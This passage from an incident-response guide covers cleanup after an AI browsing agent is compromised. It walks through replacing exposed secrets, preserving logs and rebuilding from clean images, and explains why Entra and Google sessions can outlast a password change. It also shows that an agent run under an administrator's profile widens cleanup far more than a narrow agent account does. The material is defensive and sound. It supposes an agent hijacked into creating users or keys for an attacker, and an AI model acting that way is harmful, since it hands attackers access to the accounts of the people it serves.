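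4. Replace exposed secrets. Assume the attacker has every password, key and saved login state that the agent could read, and issue the replacements from a different computer.
5. Preserve the logs. Copy the agent's transcript, the proxy's log and the audit logs of each site to storage that the affected accounts can't change. If a service is about to delete its logs, copy those at the start.
6. Rebuild from a clean image. Use one built before the compromise or from the original recipe, with current updates and without the old browser profile. Then fix the cause and repeat the checks before giving the agent an account.

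The responder should confirm that each step worked. After one of the experiments, Ghifiardi deleted the virtual machine and its disk, then checked the provider's inventory to make sure both were gone.

### Why a new password may not end a session

People often respond to a compromised account by changing its password, but existing session cookies may keep working. Microsoft documents what happens to each type of login in Entra, its identity provider:

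| Event | Cookie from a password login | Cookie from a login without a password | Token held by an application on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Still works | Still works | Still works |
| The user changes the password | Ends | Still works | Still works |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Ends | Still works | Ends |
| An administrator revokes all refresh tokens | Ends | Ends | Ends |

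An administrator who signs in with a physical security key can change the password and still leave the agent's session open. Refresh tokens last 90 days by default in most applications. Only revoking all refresh tokens ends every type of login in the table.

Even that doesn't immediately end access to every site. According to Microsoft's emergency instructions, Entra cannot directly revoke the session cookie that an application issues after single sign-on. Suppose an administrator disables an account and revokes its tokens at 10:00. An application that relies on Entra's access tokens normally stops working by about 11:00, because those tokens last an hour by default. An application with its own two-week session could stay open for two weeks unless someone ends the session in that application.

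Companies can shorten the delay. Entra can pass the disabled status to connected applications, typically every 20 to 40 minutes, and some applications then end the user's sessions. Others support continuous access evaluation, which lets an administrator revoke their tokens in near real time. Responders should know in advance which applications support neither method.

Microsoft recommends disabling the user first, then revoking the refresh tokens, and then disabling the user's registered devices. Until June 2026, the instructions for Entra used typed commands. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the page now also describes on-screen controls for a single user, where the administrator clears "Account enabled", saves, and selects "Revoke sessions".

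Google's office suite has similar gaps. Google's *Reset a user's password* lists resetting the user's sign-in cookies as a separate step for administrators after changing the password. If the company signs in through another identity provider, Google advises ending that provider's session first, because it may otherwise immediately sign the user back in. Google says that resetting the cookies can take up to an hour to sign the user out of Gmail and doesn't sign them out of apps such as Google Drive for desktop. Administrators also have to revoke access for other companies' applications separately.

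### Agent accounts and administrator profiles compared

The same six steps take very different amounts of work depending on whose logins the agent had. This table compares an administrator's signed-in profile with an agent account that can read one invoicing system.

| Step | Agent account | Administrator's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | No employee loses access | Disabling the account may lock out the person leading the response |
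| Revoke sessions | One site | The identity provider and every application with its own session |
| Remove created access | The role should not allow any; check one log | Check every console for users, keys and permissions |
| Replace secrets | One password and second factor | Every secret in the profile, including any shared passwords |
| Preserve logs | Every entry under that name is suspect | Someone must separate the agent's actions from the person's |
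| Rebuild | Replace the container | Replace the profile, check synced devices and perhaps reinstall the computer |

In the earlier example, the administrator's profile could reach 71 applications, three of them admin consoles. If reviewing a console takes four hours and reviewing any other application takes 20 minutes, the third step alone takes (3 × 4) + (68 × 20 ÷ 60), or about 35 hours. For the agent account, which can reach only one application, the same step takes 20 minutes.

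Responders also have to review the consoles first. If the review shows that the agent created a user, for example, they must find out what that user did and repeat the steps for it. They can't rely on the administrator's account for this, because an attacker may still control it. A company should keep an emergency administrator account whose password and security key have never been stored in an everyday browser, and practise using it before an incident.
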